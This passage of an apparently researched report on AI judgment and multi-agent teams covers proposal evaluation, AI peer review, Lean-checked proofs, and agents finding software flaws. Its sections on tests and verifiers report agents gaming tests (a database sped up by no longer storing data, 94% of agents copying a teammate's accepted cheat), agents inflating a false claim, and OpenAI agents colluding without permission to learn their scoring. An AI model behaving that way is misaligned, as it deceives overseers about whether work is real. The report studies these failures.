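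Baig and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly on those 18 pairs because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The models had the same rubric as the researchers, including the instruction not to focus on this. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

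Models that do well on general tests of agents did not reliably judge well on this test. Baig and colleagues place Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol among the leading models on those general tests, but both scored near chance here. With so few pairs, the test could miss a modest advantage over weaker models, and a score a little below 50% is consistent with guessing. A score well below 40% would mean that the model's preferences ran against the researchers'.

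The 77% figure overstates how well researchers agree on ordinary proposals. It applies to pairs that the team chose because one researcher saw a clear difference. Before discussion and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used little text for reasoning and had no web search.

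The proposals may also have been unusually hard for models to tell apart. Opus 4.6 had filtered them through several rounds before the researchers saw them, which could have removed the flaws that similar models notice most easily. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with experts, not which proposal would have produced better results.

### What AI reviews catch

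AI reviews can find real errors. Biswas and colleagues built the AI review system for AAAI-26. The system examined each paper in five stages, wrote a review, and then criticised and revised it. It could search for related work and run code to check calculations. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

The system was tested on 783 errors that a model had inserted into published papers. It found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. It did best on errors of correctness, at 76.4%, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, at 44.8%. The stage that checked significance had found 53.2% of the significance errors, so some were lost when the system combined its findings into one review.

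These figures include the errors found but not the false alarms, so a system that lists more possible problems has an advantage. Another model decided whether a review had found the error.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own and to dwell on minor issues. Among reviewers and senior reviewers, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would struggle to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have noticed. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI, so the ratings may reflect their attitudes to AI as well as the quality of the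 reviews.

Human review is a weak standard for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that the researchers had inserted. GPT-4 could find certain flaws of this kind. The AAAI-26 system's 63.9% comes from different papers and errors, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to argue that people reliably catch what AI reviewers miss.

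Models can also help people write better reviews. At ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. People who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The revised reviews were also longer, though, and length alone can raise ratings.

The effect of AI assistance on which papers are accepted is less clear. *Justice in Judgment* cites a study of ICLR 2024 in which borderline papers with AI-assisted reviews had higher acceptance rates, but this is a correlation. The ICML experiment is a better test because the organisers assigned policies at random. They moved 1,686 papers whose authors accepted either policy to reviewers who could not use AI, and compared them with 15,191 similar papers under the looser policy. The acceptance rates were 27.0% for the moved papers and 26.5% for the others, and the average scores were 3.31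 and 3.32 out of 6.

This result is weaker evidence about AI judgment than it seems. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's detector classified 59% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37% for the other papers, so the policies changed the share of AI-influenced reviews by only about 22 percentage points. If AI involvement raised a review's score by 0.2 points, average scores under the two policies would differ by about 0.04 points, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The looser policy also prohibited reviewers from letting a model judge the paper, though some did.

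Putting a model in charge may be worse than using it as an assistant. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which teams assessed whether social science findings were reproducible. Teams of people with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without AI.

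## Agent teams whose results are checked by proofs, tests or outcomes

An AI reviewer may give a paper a high score because it is well written, but a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Teams with a verifier of this kind help to separate two possible causes of the failures in earlier sections, the interaction between agents and what the systems rewarded. In most of those cases, agents read one another's output, and the result also went to a voter, buyer or reviewer who could not check it. Agents in a team with a verifier still interact, but a result has to pass a check to be accepted. If false results spread just as easily in these teams, interaction itself is probably at fault. If they don't, the larger problem is what the other systems rewarded.

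### How a check changes what survives

Suppose a team produces 1,000 results and only 100 are correct. A weak check, such as a lenient reviewer, accepts 95% of the correct results and 40% of the false ones. A strong check, such as a good set of tests, also accepts 95% of the correct results but only 1% of the false ones.

| Check | Correct results accepted | False results accepted | Share of accepted results that are correct |
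|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95 | 360 | 21% |
| Strong | 95 | 9 | 91% |

In general, if a share p of the results is correct, and the check accepts correct results with probability t and false ones with probability f, the correct share of the accepted results is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The difference grows when agents build on one another's work. If an agent combines five accepted results whose errors are independent, all five are correct about 64% of the time with the strong check and about 0.04% of the time with the weak check.

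Even a strong check can pass a false result if an agent tries enough times. If an agent submits 100 different versions of a false result and each independently has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Proof checkers largely avoid this problem, because no number of attempts will produce a valid proof of a false statement.

### Communication with a clear measure of success

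*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that communicated through a shared directory with agents that worked alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a communicating team succeeded as often as a group of independent agents four times its size. The tasks were hard, though, and the best success rate was only about 8%.

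In another task, agents had to shrink a program for recognising handwritten digits as much as possible while keeping it accurate. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

Both groups had the same measure of success, so these results are evidence against the idea that reading other agents' work is harmful in itself. But Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. The lack of a clear measure may help explain why many debates had poor results, since the agents could compare answers but had no outside test of them. Most of those debates also used much weaker models, which may explain part of the difference.

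### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

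| Method | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating team | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |

Within the code that the independent agents had to search, the team's cost per flaw was similar to theirs. The team looks three times as efficient overall, but about half of the flaws it found were outside that code. It was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so its total partly reflects how long Anthropic let it run. A team running the Opus 4.8 model found only 41 flaws.

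Cooperation may still have been useful, because the agents built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw. The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Using both methods would have found more flaws than using either alone.

This evidence is weaker than it would be with a mechanical check, because the arbiter is itself an agent. The 266 flaws are those a language model accepted, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the arbiter's decisions. If the arbiter runs on the same model as the team, it may also make the same mistakes. For a similar reason, Anderson recommends in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the models monitoring agents come from a different model family. However, the reviewing agents could test a reported flaw by running the program.

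The task also suited a team because the agents did not depend on one another's findings. If one missed a flaw, the others could carry on. The agents that built a game for Anthropic depended on one another much more, and their results were poor.

### Proofs that agents build together

Agents that write a long proof also depend on one another, because later theorems use earlier ones. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. They took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher.

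The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%. A team that relied on agents to approve one another's work would therefore be very unlikely to produce a correct proof this long.

Even with the verifier, the agents lost track of the state of the project in several early attempts and stopped collaborating effectively. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof still came from these attempts. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, an open platform where agents from different owners can work on the same proof.

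Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how the platform divides the work:

1. An agent submits the statement of a theorem, which nobody can then change.
2. The same agent or another one submits a proof, which may rely on other statements that nobody has proved yet.
3. Each unproved statement becomes a separate task for any agent to work on.
4. The original theorem counts as proved only when Lean has accepted proofs of everything it relies on.

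A false statement can therefore waste time, but it cannot complete a proof. In one project, an agent based its argument on a false lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one). A second agent disproved it. The first agent then added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof. The AI Village agents had no such check when they claimed that a charity had adopted their tool, and the claim grew as they repeated it.

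Prove2Me also lets users vote theorems up or down and gives contributors credit when other proofs use their statements, features that look harmful in other systems. These rewards might lead agents to work on popular theorems instead of important ones, but they don't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. This is some of the clearest evidence that agents can interact and compete for attention without losing correctness, as long as approval doesn't decide which results are accepted as correct.

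The number of agents seems to matter less than how they divide the work. Four projects on Prove2Me used three to nine agents each and took 7 to 16 days. The largest produced 151,000 lines with six agents. An earlier, centrally managed project used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines. Chen and colleagues note that the projects differed in difficulty and that the later ones used stronger models, so the comparison does not show how much the platform helped. The researcher who ran the Fermat project at Anthropic also helped design Prove2Me.

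Other machine-checked results provide less evidence about how agents interact. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which rules out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that used "instances" of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. The paper does not state how many instances the run used or how they worked together.

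Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, does not know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) explains that he trusts the proof because Lean accepted it and human experts have read and understood it. The result shows how well a verifier can establish trust in an AI-written proof, but it isn't evidence that a team does better than a single agent.

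The same is true of the software proofs that Anthropic produced with the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that has usually taken experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks, and attributes them to Claude without mentioning a team of agents.

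### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, a checker would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is a multiple of seven, which is true only because no such numbers exist.

Errors of this kind are common in AI-written mathematics. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the intended claim. The audit used an automated judge, so the exact figure is uncertain. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (about 13%) that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed.

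Running more checkers does not solve this problem. Six checkers accepted the 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Using several guards against a bug in any one of them, but all six check the same statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. This comparison works only when a trusted version of the statement already exists.

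Prove2Me has people check the main theorem, its definitions and a few important lemmas before agents start work. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that has not seen the original translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. Agents can add thousands of other lemmas without this review, because a badly stated lemma is harmless unless it helps prove the main theorem, and Lean checks whether it does. People therefore compare far fewer statements than the agents write, though the translating agent can still make mistakes.

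The hard part of verifying software is stating everything the program should do. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a file compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The proof would need a further requirement to rule out a compressor that saves no space.

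The proofs for the 123 libraries are also limited. They cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries, and show that these would finish without crashing on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a particular type of chip, a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right statement to prove and the right model of the program. They work for a company that sells verification services, which gives them a reason to stress the need for expertise, but the errors in AI-written mathematics support their point.

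### Tests that agents can game

Tests are easier to write than proofs, but they check only selected cases. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, which made the program useless even though it passed its tests.

In a team, one agent's successful cheat could encourage others to cheat, but the evidence is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer then put an approved cheat into a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, which suggests a true copying rate below about 1.5% for that set-up. It also never removed the cheat.

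Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code that agents read. If so, the reward matters more than the interaction. But Mawer tested only one coding agent on one project, so differences between models or tasks could also explain the gap.

Agents can also work together against a check. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents had cooperated without permission during a test. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how they were being scored.

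### Questions without a verifier

Most questions, even many about software, have no proof or test that settles them. Automated tools can detect a crash, but a logic bug breaks an unstated rule about how a program should behave, often without visible failure. For example, a shop's website might apply the same discount twice and otherwise run normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

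In AI research, agents have done well on problems with a measurable result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), agents reduced ten out of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But in *TASTE*, most models did little better than guessing when they had to choose between research proposals without an experiment to show which was better.

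The two studies set different tasks, so having a measurable result may not explain the whole difference. A sycophancy score is also a proxy, because a method could stop a model from flattering users in the ways the test covers but leave other kinds of flattery unchanged.
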